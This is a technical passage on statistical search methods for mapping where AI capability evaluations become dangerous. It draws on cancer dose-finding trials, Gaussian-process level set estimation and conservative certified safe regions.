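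**Escalation with overdose control** (EWOC) updates a curve in the same way but picks the next dose so that its probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is α, often 25%. It calculates this from a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, that used this approach. Each new patient or group received the largest dose with less than a 25% probability that the risk of severe side effects exceeded 33%.

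*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) shows that the rule is equivalent to treating an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. An overdose therefore counts three times as much as an underdose when α is 25%, and the same when α is 50%.

### What the cap buys and what it costs

Unlike a crossing budget, a cap of this kind limits the probability that each test is a crossing, so the expected total grows with the number of tests. Thirty patients at α = 25% would mean seven or eight overdoses on average. To expect only two, the researchers would need α of about 7%, which means treating an overdose as 14 times as bad as an underdose. The actual number could still be higher than two, and the calculation could be wrong if the assumed curve or the starting beliefs about it are wrong.

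Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared the three designs in simulated trials. The right dose always harmed 20% of patients, but the next dose up harmed 71%, 42% or 34%, depending on which dose-toxicity curve they simulated.

| Harmed one dose too high | Design | Right final dose | Final dose too high | Patients overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 3+3 | 68% | 2% | 18% |
| 71% | CRM | 76% | 3% | 9% |
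| 71% | EWOC | 70% | 20% | 12% |
| 42% | 3+3 | 49% | 19% | 23% |
| 42% | CRM | 74% | 8% | 15% |
| 42% | EWOC | 57% | 33% | 30% |
| 34% | 3+3 | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| 34% | CRM | 54% | 22% | 16% |
| 34% | EWOC | 40% | 51% | 36% |

CRM was the most accurate design and overdosed the smallest share of patients. But its trials were larger, with up to 21 or 24 patients compared with an average of 13 to 15 for the 3+3 rule, and the number of patients overdosed was roughly two to four per trial under both designs. So CRM's main advantage was that it gave more information for about the same number of crossings, by adding tests on the safe side.

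The results for EWOC are surprising because it explicitly limits overdoses, yet it had the most on two of the three curves. The simulation software allowed α to rise during a trial, which may have loosened the cap. The version of CRM tested was also fairly cautious, typically choosing doses with an estimated risk below the target. However, Tighiouart and Rogatko report that, in other simulations, Chu, Lin and Shih found fewer overdoses with EWOC than with CRM, whether α was fixed or rising.

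Even a cap that works as intended holds only on average over the curves that the researchers considered plausible at the start. On a particular curve, the share of overdosed patients can be well above α. The cap also applies only to the tests, not the conclusion. On the shallowest curve, the final dose chosen using EWOC was too high in half the trials, which in an AI evaluation would be a missed danger. An evaluator needs a separate rule for the final verdict, which can be stricter than the rule for choosing tests.

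A tight limit on crossings slows learning. Chu, Lin and Shih found that EWOC with a fixed α generally took longer to settle on the right dose than CRM or a version with a rising α. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* that a similar model with a 25% overdose limit often missed the right dose and tended to stop early. A search that stops early has few crossings but leaves much of the safe region unexplored.

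Researchers often begin with a low α and raise it as they learn. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a 1999 trial of the cancer drug R115777 that raised α from 30% to 50%. After 33 patients, the dose for the next patient was 328 milligrams per square metre of body surface, but the 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from about 160 to 536. Even a well-designed search can leave the boundary very uncertain after a few dozen noisy tests.

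Sophisticated designs also depend on their starting assumptions, especially when there are few levels. Hinsley (2019), in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with only three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average, and CRM found it 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the starting beliefs and the size of the patient groups. The earlier cyber example has only four time limits, so an evaluator might gain little from using a statistical model.

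Regulators have sometimes preferred rules that do not rely on a model. In 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration rejected a trial that used EWOC. Among other things, the agency told the researchers not to raise the dose if at least a third of patients at a level had severe side effects, "even if the model recommends it". Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) disagreed with the decision in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*. The agency had required a design that treats one patient per dose until side effects appear. In their simulations, this design was less accurate than EWOC, and it could cause severe side effects in nearly half of patients when it started at too high a dose. Rogatko helped to develop EWOC, so he was not neutral. The two approaches can be combined by letting a model choose the next test and using a simple stopping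 rule in case the model is wrong.

Dose-finding designs in cancer trials try to spend little time at low doses because an underdosed patient may lose a chance of treatment. AI evaluators don't have this problem, since a test far below the danger threshold takes only time and money. They can therefore use a lower α than doctors do and make up for it with more tests on the safe side.

### If danger does not rise steadily

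All of these methods assume that danger never falls as the condition increases. Li and colleagues found that most of the cancer trials they reviewed made the same assumption. It can fail for AI models, because later training may teach a model to refuse a task it used to attempt, and further training may then bring the ability back.

Suppose copies 40 to 45 in the opening example are dangerous, copies 46 to 79 are safe, and every copy from 80 onwards is dangerous. Under the 14-test plan, copies 14, 27, 39 and 50 all test safe. The first crossing comes at copy 84, and tests of copies 78, 79 and 80 then lead to the conclusion that everything below 80 is safe. This misses six dangerous copies, and none of the test results reveals the mistake. Testing one copy at a time would stop at copy 40 and rule out the 34 safe copies from 46 to 79.

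A statistical model that can only draw rising curves does not solve this problem, because it will fit a rising curve to any results and may attribute a dangerous result in the pocket to chance. Ruling out every possible pocket would require testing all 100 copies, including 27 crossings. Testing every sixth copy below the apparent boundary instead takes at most 13 more tests and will find any pocket of six or more copies, but it can miss smaller ones.

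Evaluators can sometimes make the assumption true by definition. If they also count a break-in within one hour as a break-in within four, the success rate cannot fall as the time limit rises, as long as the model behaves the same way whatever the limit. They cannot do this for successive versions of a model.

Danger can also seem erratic because another condition changes between tests. Tighiouart and Rogatko use a completed trial of the cancer drug ABR-217620 to show that ignoring an important difference between patients when choosing doses gives many patients severe side effects and many others too low a dose, because no single dose was right for everybody. Likewise, if a model's tools vary from test to test, the time limit at which it becomes dangerous varies too, so an evaluator has to search over time limits and tools together.

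## Level set estimation over several conditions

In the egg puzzle and the cancer trials, the search runs along a single line, such as a series of saved copies or a range of doses. On a line, the boundary lies between a safe result and a dangerous one. When time limits and tools vary together, the boundary is a curve across the table of conditions, and locating one point on it leaves the rest unknown. There may also be several separate dangerous regions, so an evaluator who finds one and searches only around it can miss the others.

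**Level set estimation** means choosing tests one at a time to learn which side of the threshold each condition is on. To save tests, an evaluator needs a way to use the result from one condition to estimate the results for neighbouring conditions. Most methods use a Gaussian process for this.

### Predictions with error bars

A **Gaussian process** is a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untested condition. The prediction stays near the test result, with small uncertainty, when the condition is close to a tested one. As the distance from tested conditions grows, the prediction returns to what the evaluator assumed at the start and the uncertainty increases.

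The **kernel** is a formula for how alike the values of *f* at two conditions are likely to be. A common choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−*r*²/2ℓ²),

where *r* is the distance between the two conditions, *s* is the uncertainty before any test, and ℓ is a length that controls smoothness. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, explain, a larger ℓ assumes a smoother function, so results carry over further. The evaluator also has to decide what distance means, for example how many extra hours make as much difference as a set of security tools.

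Suppose *t* tests have given results *y*, each with random error of variance *v*. The predicted mean μ and the uncertainty σ at a condition *x* are then

μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**(*x*)ᵀ(*K* + *vI*)⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ(*K* + *vI*)⁻¹**k**(*x*).

Here *m* is the starting prediction, **k**(*x*) lists the kernel values between *x* and each tested condition, *K* holds the kernel values between each pair of tested conditions, and *I* is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results, usually with the most weight on results from conditions similar to *x*. The chance that *x* is dangerous is Φ((μ(*x*) − *h*)/σ(*x*)), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

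For example, suppose the starting prediction is a 30% success rate everywhere, with an uncertainty of 0.30, and the threshold is 50%. The evaluator runs a single test of 20 attempts at one condition, and 12 succeed. The error variance is about 0.01.

| Condition | Correlation with tested condition | Predicted success rate | Uncertainty | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the test | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25% |
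| The tested condition | 1 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 77% |
| A close neighbour | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 53% |
| A distant condition | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 28% |

The formula for σ contains the locations of the tests but not their results, so an evaluator can work out in advance how much a planned batch of tests will reduce the uncertainty. But surprising results do not widen the error bars unless the evaluator re-estimates the kernel. If *f* is rougher than the kernel implies, the error bars will be too narrow.

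### The straddle rule

According to *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005), two obvious ways of choosing the next test work badly. A search that always tests the condition most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold finds one piece of the boundary and stays there. Testing wherever the uncertainty is greatest puts many tests at the edges of the space and eventually covers everything, including conditions far from the threshold.

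Their **straddle rule** combines the two aims. Each candidate test gets the score

1.96σ(*x*) − |μ(*x*) − *h*|.

The evaluator runs the test with the highest score, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. A test scores high if its predicted value is uncertain and close to the threshold. A negative score means that the threshold lies outside the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

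Take three candidates and a threshold of 0.5:

| Candidate | μ | σ | 95% interval | Straddle score | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.40 | −0.102 | 0.003% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.146 | 31% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.99 | **0.292** | 69% |

The rule picks C, which is probably dangerous. B and C are equally hard to classify, because each has a 31% chance of being on the opposite side of the threshold from its prediction. C scores higher only because its uncertainty is twice as large. The score doesn't depend on which side of the threshold the prediction falls. If C's predicted rate were 0.40, its score would still be 0.292, but its chance of being dangerous would be 31%.

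### Above, below or undecided

The straddle rule chooses tests, but it doesn't include a rule for when to declare a condition safe or dangerous. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, supplied one in an algorithm they called LSE. Every condition starts as undecided, and each round has four steps:

1. For each undecided condition, calculate the interval μ(*x*) ± √β σ(*x*), and keep only the part that overlaps with all the earlier intervals for that condition.
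2. If the whole interval lies above *h* − ε, classify the condition as above the threshold. If it lies entirely at or below *h* + ε, classify it as below. The number ε is the error that the evaluator will tolerate.
3. For each condition that is still undecided, measure how far the interval extends above the threshold and how far below, and take the smaller distance. Test the condition where this is largest.
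4. Update the Gaussian process, and stop once no condition is undecided.

LSE never changes a classification. Gotovos and colleagues set √β to 3 in their experiments. With that value and ε = 0.02, A's interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45, so LSE classifies it as below the threshold. B and C stay undecided. The smaller distance is 0.25 for B and 0.50 for C, so LSE again tests C next. If √β is 1.96 and the evaluator skips the overlap in step 1, the smaller distance equals the straddle score.

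LSE comes with a guarantee if β grows during the search according to

β*ₜ* = 2 log(*N*π²*t*²/6δ),

where *N* is the number of candidate conditions, *t* is the round and δ is the chance of failure that the evaluator accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, any condition that LSE puts on the wrong side has a true value within ε of the threshold. If *h* is 0.50 and ε is 0.05, LSE may call a condition with a success rate of 54% safe, but not one with 56%. The guarantee treats missed dangers and false alarms alike. An evaluator who cannot accept a missed danger at 54% could run the search with a threshold of 0.45 instead.

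Gotovos and colleagues also proved that the search ends. The distance in step 3 shrinks at least as fast as a constant times √(β*ₜ*γ*ₜ*/*t*). Here γ*ₜ* is the **maximum information gain**, the most that *t* tests could reveal about *f*. It grows slowly when *f* is smooth, because neighbouring tests reveal much the same thing. For the kernel above, a search over *d* variables needs no more than about *T* tests, where *T* is the smallest number satisfying

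*T*/(log *T*)^(*d*+2) ≥ *C*/ε².

The constant *C* depends on the kernel, the set of conditions and δ. Halving ε takes somewhat more than four times as many tests under this bound.

The guaranteed version is very cautious in practice. For the 12 conditions in the earlier cyber example, with δ at 5%, √β starts at about 3.5 and reaches 4.9 by the twentieth test. At 4.9, even A would still be undecided. Gotovos and colleagues called their bound fairly conservative and therefore used the smaller value of 3, so the guarantee does not cover their own experiments. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues, 2024) replaces the growing multiplier with one drawn at random in each round, and proves that the expected error then shrinks in proportion to √(γ*ₜ*/*t*), without the factor β*ₜ*.

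All these guarantees depend on the assumption that *f* behaves like a random draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel. Test results cannot confirm this assumption for untested conditions.

### Looking one test ahead

Straddle and LSE score each candidate on its own, while **stepwise uncertainty reduction** scores a candidate by how much the test would improve the whole map. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues developed it in *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2011) for engineers who want to know how often a system will fail. For each of a dozen possible results of testing a candidate, a computer updates the Gaussian process as if the result were real and adds up the remaining chances of misclassification over all conditions. The chance of misclassifying a condition is min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that it is dangerous. The computer averages the dozen totals,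 weighted by how likely each result is, and the evaluator runs the test with the lowest average.

Suppose that A, B and C are unrelated and that a test again consists of 20 attempts, with an error variance of 0.01. Before the test, the expected number of misclassified conditions is 0.62. Testing B would reduce it to 0.52 and testing C to 0.44, while testing A would change it very little, so this method also picks C. If there is a fourth condition that always has the same value as B, testing B helps to classify both and reduces the expected number of errors by 0.19, compared with 0.18 for C. The method then picks B, while the straddle rule would still pick C.

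The method needs far more computing than straddle because it recalculates the predictions for every candidate and every possible result, but this matters little if a test takes hours. It also treats each test as if it were the last, because planning more than a few tests ahead is too complex to calculate. Bect and colleagues assumed that repeating a test gives the same result, which is true of many engineering simulations but not of attempts by an AI model. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) extends the approach to tests whose results vary randomly.

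### More variables, more tests

The bound for LSE seems to grow slowly with the number of variables *d*, but this depends on the kernel's assumption that *f* is extremely smooth, and the constant *C* can be large. In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) made weaker assumptions and asked how many tests are needed in the worst case if results contain no random error. The table shows how this number grows with *d* for an error tolerance of 0.1. It leaves out constants, which can also rise steeply with *d*, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

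| Variables | *f* has a limited slope | The slope also changes gradually | The boundary is also well-behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 316 |

The formulas for the columns are 1/ε*ᵈ*, 1/ε^(*d*/2) and 1/ε^((*d*−1)/2). In the first two columns, an evenly spaced grid has the same worst-case growth rate as the best possible adaptive search. This is because a small pocket of danger could sit anywhere in an otherwise flat safe region, and only testing there can rule it out.

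Adaptive search does better when it can discard large parts of the space early, such as when *f* has a simple bowl shape. Even then, the boundary is large, forming a curve with two variables and a surface with three. An evaluator mapping the boundary has to follow all of it, whereas finding the highest value of *f* may require locating only one point. An evaluator with six variables should therefore try to fix some of them or find an assumption that rules out pockets, such as that more time and better tools never reduce performance.

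### Measured savings

Bryan and colleagues compared several rules on artificial functions with known boundaries. They counted the tests each rule needed to classify 99% of points correctly, or 95% for the four-variable function.

| Rule for choosing tests | Two variables | Two variables, with jumps | Four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
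| Chance of misclassification × uncertainty | 113 | **740** | 1,362 |
| Straddle | **106** | 963 | **1,265** |

Straddle needed about half as many tests as the greatest-uncertainty rule on the two smooth functions, and between a fifth and a sixth as many as random testing. But it needed twelve times as many tests with four variables as with two, even though the required accuracy was lower.

Gotovos and colleagues tested LSE on real measurements of internet delays and of algae in Lake Zurich. It performed about as well as straddle, and both clearly beat the greatest-uncertainty rule. In a simulation of a camera-guided pendulum, Katz and colleagues used a related rule to find most of the safe set with 5,000 runs, compared with 4.41 million for a full grid. This comparison exaggerates the savings, because the grid was a reference for checking the results and used 10,000 runs at every point,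 far more than most points needed.

Published savings can also leave out the measurements used to choose the kernel. For the internet data, Gotovos and colleagues first fitted the kernel to 200 randomly chosen measurements. An evaluator with no earlier data would have to run such tests too, and some of them would be crossings.

### When to stop

Many searches end when the money runs out. In *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) offer a stopping rule based on accuracy. They set a narrow margin around the threshold and add a third verdict, "too close to call", for conditions within it. Each condition gets a doubt score, which is the smallest of three probabilities: that it is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it is outside the margin. The search stops when the scores of all conditions add up to less than an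 allowed total. If that total is 0.05, the probability that all the verdicts are correct is at least 95%, provided the Gaussian process is right.

With a margin from 0.45 to 0.55, B and C each have a score of 0.31, so the search continues. Suppose further tests bring B to a predicted rate of 0.49 with an uncertainty of 0.02. B still has a 31% chance of being dangerous, but only a 2.4% chance of lying outside the margin, so its score falls to 0.024 and the search can move on. Because B's status is still uncertain, it is sensible to treat it as dangerous. Without the margin, an evaluator could keep testing B, and each test might be a crossing.

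The rule becomes strict when there are many conditions, because their scores add up. With 1,000 conditions and an allowed total of 0.05, the average score must fall below 0.00005. In experiments that included data on silicon ingots, Ishibashi and colleagues found that the rule stopped the search once the estimate was accurate enough.

### When performance jumps

A success rate may jump from 10% to 90% when an AI model gets one crucial tool. There is then a boundary, but no condition has a success rate of exactly 50%. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, point out that a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel blurs such a jump and can put the boundary in the wrong place. If the Gaussian process predicts a gradual rise, it may estimate rates below the threshold just past the jump, so dangerous conditions are classed as safe.

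They train a **support vector machine**, a method that draws a dividing surface between two groups of points, instead of predicting *f*. It uses only whether each result was above or below the threshold. They then spread new tests out along the current surface. In their simulations, this generally needed fewer tests than methods based on Gaussian processes. However, they assumed results without random error, and with 20 noisy attempts per test, some labels would be wrong.

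The older rules can work on functions with jumps. On Bryan and colleagues' function with jumps, straddle reached 99% accuracy with an eighth of the tests that random choice needed, though it took nine times as many tests as on the smooth function of two variables.

### Fewer tests or fewer crossings

These methods reduce the number of tests by concentrating them near the boundary, where the search repeatedly crosses to the hazardous side. Reducing the total number of tests is therefore a different aim from limiting the number of hazardous ones.

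Bryan and colleagues' own application shows how far apart the two can be. They searched for combinations of seven cosmological quantities, such as the density of dark matter, that fit measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. An earlier study had used a grid of 5.6 million points. Straddle used about 600,000, roughly a tenth as many, but far more of them fell in the three regions of good fit:

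| Region | Grid | Straddle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,118 | 16,055 |
| Second | 2,825 | 9,634 |
| Third | 0 | 5,488 |

For a cosmologist this is an excellent result, because the method needed nine-tenths fewer tests than the grid and found a third region that the grid had missed. If those regions had been dangerous, the method would have caused six times as many crossings as the grid, but the grid would have left one dangerous region undiscovered.

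Whether a boundary-seeking search makes fewer crossings than random testing depends largely on the size of the dangerous region. If half the tests in a boundary-seeking search are crossings, Straddle's 106 tests on the function of two variables would include 53. Random testing crosses in proportion to the size of the region, so its 617 tests would include about 154 crossings if a quarter of all conditions were dangerous, but only six if 1% were. The two methods would make equal numbers of crossings if about 9% were dangerous. When danger is common, one search can reduce both attempts and crossings, as testing only along the boundary did in the cyber example, where a quarter of the conditions are dangerous. When danger is rare, these two aims conflict unless good containment makes crossings harmless.

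The choice among the three candidates shows this conflict. A test of C removes 0.18 expected errors and a test of B removes 0.095, so C is the better choice per test. But C has a 69% chance of being a crossing, compared with 31% for B. C therefore removes 0.26 errors per expected crossing and B removes 0.31, so an evaluator whose crossing budget is tighter than the budget for tests should choose B. C is also more likely to be far past the boundary, with a 23% chance of a true success rate above 75%, compared with about 0.1% for B.

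These searches add to the exposure in two ways. Bryan and colleagues warn that straddle tends to test the edges of the space too often, because uncertainty is high there. In a capability evaluation, one of those edges combines the longest runs with the best tools. The searches also usually begin with tests spread evenly over the whole space. Bect and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of ten tests per variable, which in the cyber example means 20 tests, about five of them crossings, before the evaluator has any results to guide the search.

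An evaluator can choose tests to limit another quantity as well as uncertainty. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, limit the distance flown by aircraft that map wildfire smoke. Repeated halving needs few measurements but makes the aircraft fly a long way. Their method minimises the remaining uncertainty plus λ times the distance flown. When λ is zero, this is ordinary halving. Increasing λ shortens the aircraft's moves, especially early on. On real air-quality data, the method had about a fifth of the error of competing methods at less than half the cost.

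Exposure could replace distance in such a formula, but an evaluator doesn't know before a test whether it will be a crossing, whereas an aircraft's operator knows the length of a flight before take-off. The evaluator has to use the Gaussian process's estimate of the chance of danger instead, either to penalize a test or to forbid it. That estimate is least reliable far from any earlier test, where a wrong guess can also put a test deepest in the dangerous region.

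## Drawing the boundary on the cautious side

However an evaluator chooses the tests, other people will act on the resulting map of safe and dangerous conditions. The usual way to draw it is to call a condition safe if its probability of being safe is above 50%. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (Friedli, Gautier and colleagues, 2025) explains that this cut-off gives the lowest chance of misclassifying each condition. But it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, and a condition at the edge of the mapped safe region has an almost even chance of being dangerous.

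A **conservative estimate** is a safe region deliberately drawn small, so that most of its errors are false alarms. An evaluator certifies the conditions inside it as safe and treats everything else as possibly dangerous.

### Each point or the whole region

Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, gave the definition that later work uses. For a safe region, the conservative estimate is the largest region *C* for which

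P(*f*(*x*) < *h* for every *x* in *C*) ≥ α.

The definition has to ask for the largest region because an empty one contains no dangerous conditions and would pass at any α.

A simpler and more common rule includes every condition whose individual chance of being safe is at least α. This pointwise rule is weaker because small chances of error add up. Suppose five conditions have a 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% chance of being dangerous. All five pass a pointwise 95% rule, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all five are safe is only 90%.

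To build the conservative estimate, the evaluator adds the conditions one at a time, starting with the safest, and recalculates the chance that all of them are safe. With α = 95%, the evaluator stops after three conditions, because the chance falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, then 96.9%, and a fourth would lower it to 94.0%. If the conditions were so closely related that the riskiest was dangerous whenever any of the others was, the chance that all five are safe would be 96%, and the evaluator could certify them all.

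This order of adding conditions is a shortcut that doesn't always find the largest region. For example, two conditions that each have a 3% chance of danger but always fail together reduce confidence less than two that each have a 2% chance and fail separately.

A Gaussian process supplies the correlations between conditions. Azzimonti and Ginsbourger (2016), in *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors*, worked out how to calculate the joint probability for thousands of points. They gave two examples, each with two variables and 15 tests. A 95% guarantee for the whole region required each point to be safe with probability 99.8% in one example and 99.3% in the other. The regions contained more than 1,200 grid points, so if the points had been independent, each would have needed a probability of about 99.996%.

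Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, compared the rules on a single line using ten tests. They drew 100 functions that fitted the test results and counted how often each estimated region was entirely correct. This table gives the average errors as shares of the whole line, and "safe" means the region they wanted to certify.

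| Rule | Chance each point must reach | Whole region correct | Dangerous but certified | Safe but left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely safe than not | 50% | 7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| Pointwise 95% | 95% | 87% | 0.06% | 16.8% |
| Conservative 95% | 98.7% | 95% | 0.01% | 18.7% |

The pointwise region contained a mistake in 13% of cases, although every point in it had passed a 95% test. The conservative estimate fixed this by excluding only another 1.9% of the line. Most of the reduction came from the earlier move from the 50% cut-off to the pointwise rule.

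The pointwise region's mistakes were also tiny, covering 0.06% of the line on average. Whether a guarantee for the whole region is worth having depends on how people arrive at the conditions. Users who ended up at random combinations of tools and time would rarely land on one that the evaluator had wrongly certified, but a criminal who tries one combination after another may find one. The stricter guarantee is therefore usually the relevant one for dangerous capabilities.

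The same calculation can also produce a region that is almost certainly all dangerous, which leaves an undecided strip between that region and the one certified as safe. *Mixed-Precision GPU Acceleration for Confidence Regions of Spatial Excursion Sets* (2026) uses the terms inner and outer confidence regions. Here, the inner region is the one that is almost certainly all dangerous, and the outer region is everything not certified as safe. With probability α, the outer region contains every dangerous condition.

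These regions normally hold for one threshold chosen in advance. *SCoRES* (2025), a software package, starts from upper and lower limits that contain the whole function with a stated probability, and uses them to find regions valid for every threshold at once. This would suit AI developers, who revise their thresholds, because an evaluator could move the threshold from 50% to 40% after seeing the results and keep the guarantee. However, a guarantee that covers more thresholds usually certifies less at any one of them.

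### Choosing tests that enlarge the certified region

Azzimonti and Ginsbourger drew conservative estimates from tests that had already been run. Azzimonti and colleagues went further and chose the tests to improve the estimate. Since α already limits missed dangers, they tried to reduce the safe area that the estimate leaves out. On a list of conditions, the expected amount left out is

*H* = the sum of P(*x* is safe) over all conditions *x* that are not certified.

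Their method, a form of stepwise uncertainty reduction, picks the test expected to leave the lowest *H*. Recalculating the joint probability every time would be too slow, so the computer keeps the current cut-off for each point fixed (98.7% in the example above) while it compares candidates.

The three candidates from the previous section show how this changes the choice. A, with a 0.003% chance of danger, is already certified. B has a 31% chance of danger and C has 69%, so *H* = 0.69 + 0.31 = 1.00. A test of 20 attempts has a 17% chance of certifying B at 95%, but only an 8% chance of certifying C. The conservative method therefore tests B, whereas straddle and ordinary stepwise uncertainty reduction both chose C. Testing C would reduce uncertainty more, but C is probably dangerous, so the result would rarely enlarge the certified region.

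Azzimonti and colleagues tried the method on a problem from the French institute for nuclear safety, which wanted to know how to store plutonium dioxide safely. The two variables were the density of the material and the thickness of the water around it. The outcome was k-effective, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost. An uncontrolled chain reaction occurs at 1.0, and the researchers set the safe limit at 0.92.

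Each evaluation was an expensive computer simulation. The search began with 15 evaluations spread over the whole space and then added 60 in batches of three. A grid of 2,500 evaluations served as the true answer, with 88% of the space safe. The researchers repeated the search from ten different starting sets and measured the safe area missing from the final 95% estimate:

| Rule for choosing the 60 evaluations | Median safe area left out, compared with the standard design |
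|---|---|
| Reduce all misclassification, using a 50% cut-off | 12% less |
| Reduce all misclassification, using the conservative cut-off | 25% less |
| Reduce only the safe area left out | 27% less |

The standard design reduces average uncertainty over the whole space without taking the limit into account. Aiming to reduce misclassification instead accounted for 12 percentage points of the improvement, even with a 50% cut-off, and switching to the conservative cut-off added another 13. Ignoring the other kind of error then made little difference.

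### The safe area given up

A conservative estimate can be correct and still be too small to be useful. Azzimonti and colleagues measured this on random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process they used for prediction. Their model was therefore right by construction, and the losses came only from having too few tests.

With two variables and 83 tests, the safe area left out ranged from 31% of the certified area under the best rule to 143% under the standard design, so the best rule certified about three-quarters of the safe area and the standard design about two-fifths. The expected dangerous area inside the certified region was only 0.016% of that region. The theoretical limit at α = 95% is 5%, but that is for the worst case, in which the whole certified region is dangerous whenever the estimate is wrong.

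With five variables and 126 tests, the method almost failed, certifying only about a thousandth of the safe volume. In these simulations, a test result carried over only about a fifth of the way along each variable. Dividing each variable into fifths gives 25 blocks with two variables and 3,125 with five, so 126 tests left most of the 3,125 blocks untested. An evaluator could truthfully report such a region as safe with 95% confidence even though it leaves out nearly all the safe conditions, so anyone who publishes a certified region should also publish its size.

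Raising α has less of a downside than one might expect. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used recorded data to estimate the starting states from which a controller can keep a moving system safe. They widened the model's error bars until the bars had the chosen probability of containing the true behaviour everywhere at once.

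| Confidence required | Safe set recovered, error bars set by simulation | Safe set recovered, error bars set by a general formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 68.3% | 48.7% |

Raising the confidence level from 50% to 99.9% with the better calculation reduced coverage of the safe set by about ten percentage points. Because the error bars had to hold everywhere, they were already 4.3 times the model's uncertainty at 50%, and they grew only to 5.6 times at 99.9%. The general formula was wastefully cautious, giving 99.7% confidence when Oh and colleagues set it to 50%.

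The choice of kernel mattered more than the confidence level. On another system, with 50 observations, a very smooth kernel recovered 92.4% of the safe set and a rougher one recovered 57.0%. Both estimates lay inside the true safe set. A method that assumed only a maximum slope recovered 11.4%, even though Oh and colleagues gave it the correct maximum.

The smooth kernel did well here because the true system was a simple polynomial. If a model's performance jumps, an evaluator who assumes smoothness could certify conditions beyond the jump. Azzimonti and colleagues warn that their estimates are not necessarily conservative if the Gaussian process is unreliable, and suggest comparing the results at α = 95%, 99% and 99.5%. A higher α widens every error bar, which may be enough if they are all slightly too narrow, but it gives little protection against a small dangerous region that is almost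 impossible under the kernel.

### A lower threshold and a higher confidence level

The nuclear case had two margins of safety. The limit was 0.92, below the 1.0 needed for a chain reaction, and the estimate had to be below that limit everywhere with 95% probability. US law also combines these two margins. Under eCFR's *Criticality accident requirements*, a power plant without a monitoring system for detecting chain reactions must show that k-effective in its fresh fuel racks stays at or below 0.95, "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level". The calculation must assume the most reactive fuel and racks flooded with plain water, which adds a further margin.

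In AI, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a counterpart to the lowered limit in its "alert thresholds", which are set below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. Its description of these thresholds doesn't give the probability that a model below the alert threshold is also below the critical level.

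A high α covers uncertainty from having too few tests, so the margin it adds shrinks as tests accumulate. A lowered threshold adds a fixed margin, which can also cover errors that more tests of the same kind would not reveal, such as criminals getting better results from the model than the evaluator did.

The table shows how they combine for one condition with a true threshold of 50%. The evaluator can lower the threshold to 40%, require 95% confidence, or do both. For each policy, the table gives the highest predicted success rate the evaluator would accept as safe and the chance that a condition at that limit is really dangerous. The last column assumes that criminals succeed ten percentage points more often than the evaluator's tests suggest.

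| Policy | Uncertainty σ | Highest rate accepted | Chance of danger | Chance if criminals do 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold only | 0.10 | 40% | 16% | 50% |
| 95% confidence only | 0.10 | 34% | 5% | 26% |
| Both | 0.10 | 24% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Lower threshold only | 0.02 | 40% | Under 0.001% | 50% |
| 95% confidence only | 0.02 | 47% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| Both | 0.02 | 37% | Under 0.001% | 5% |

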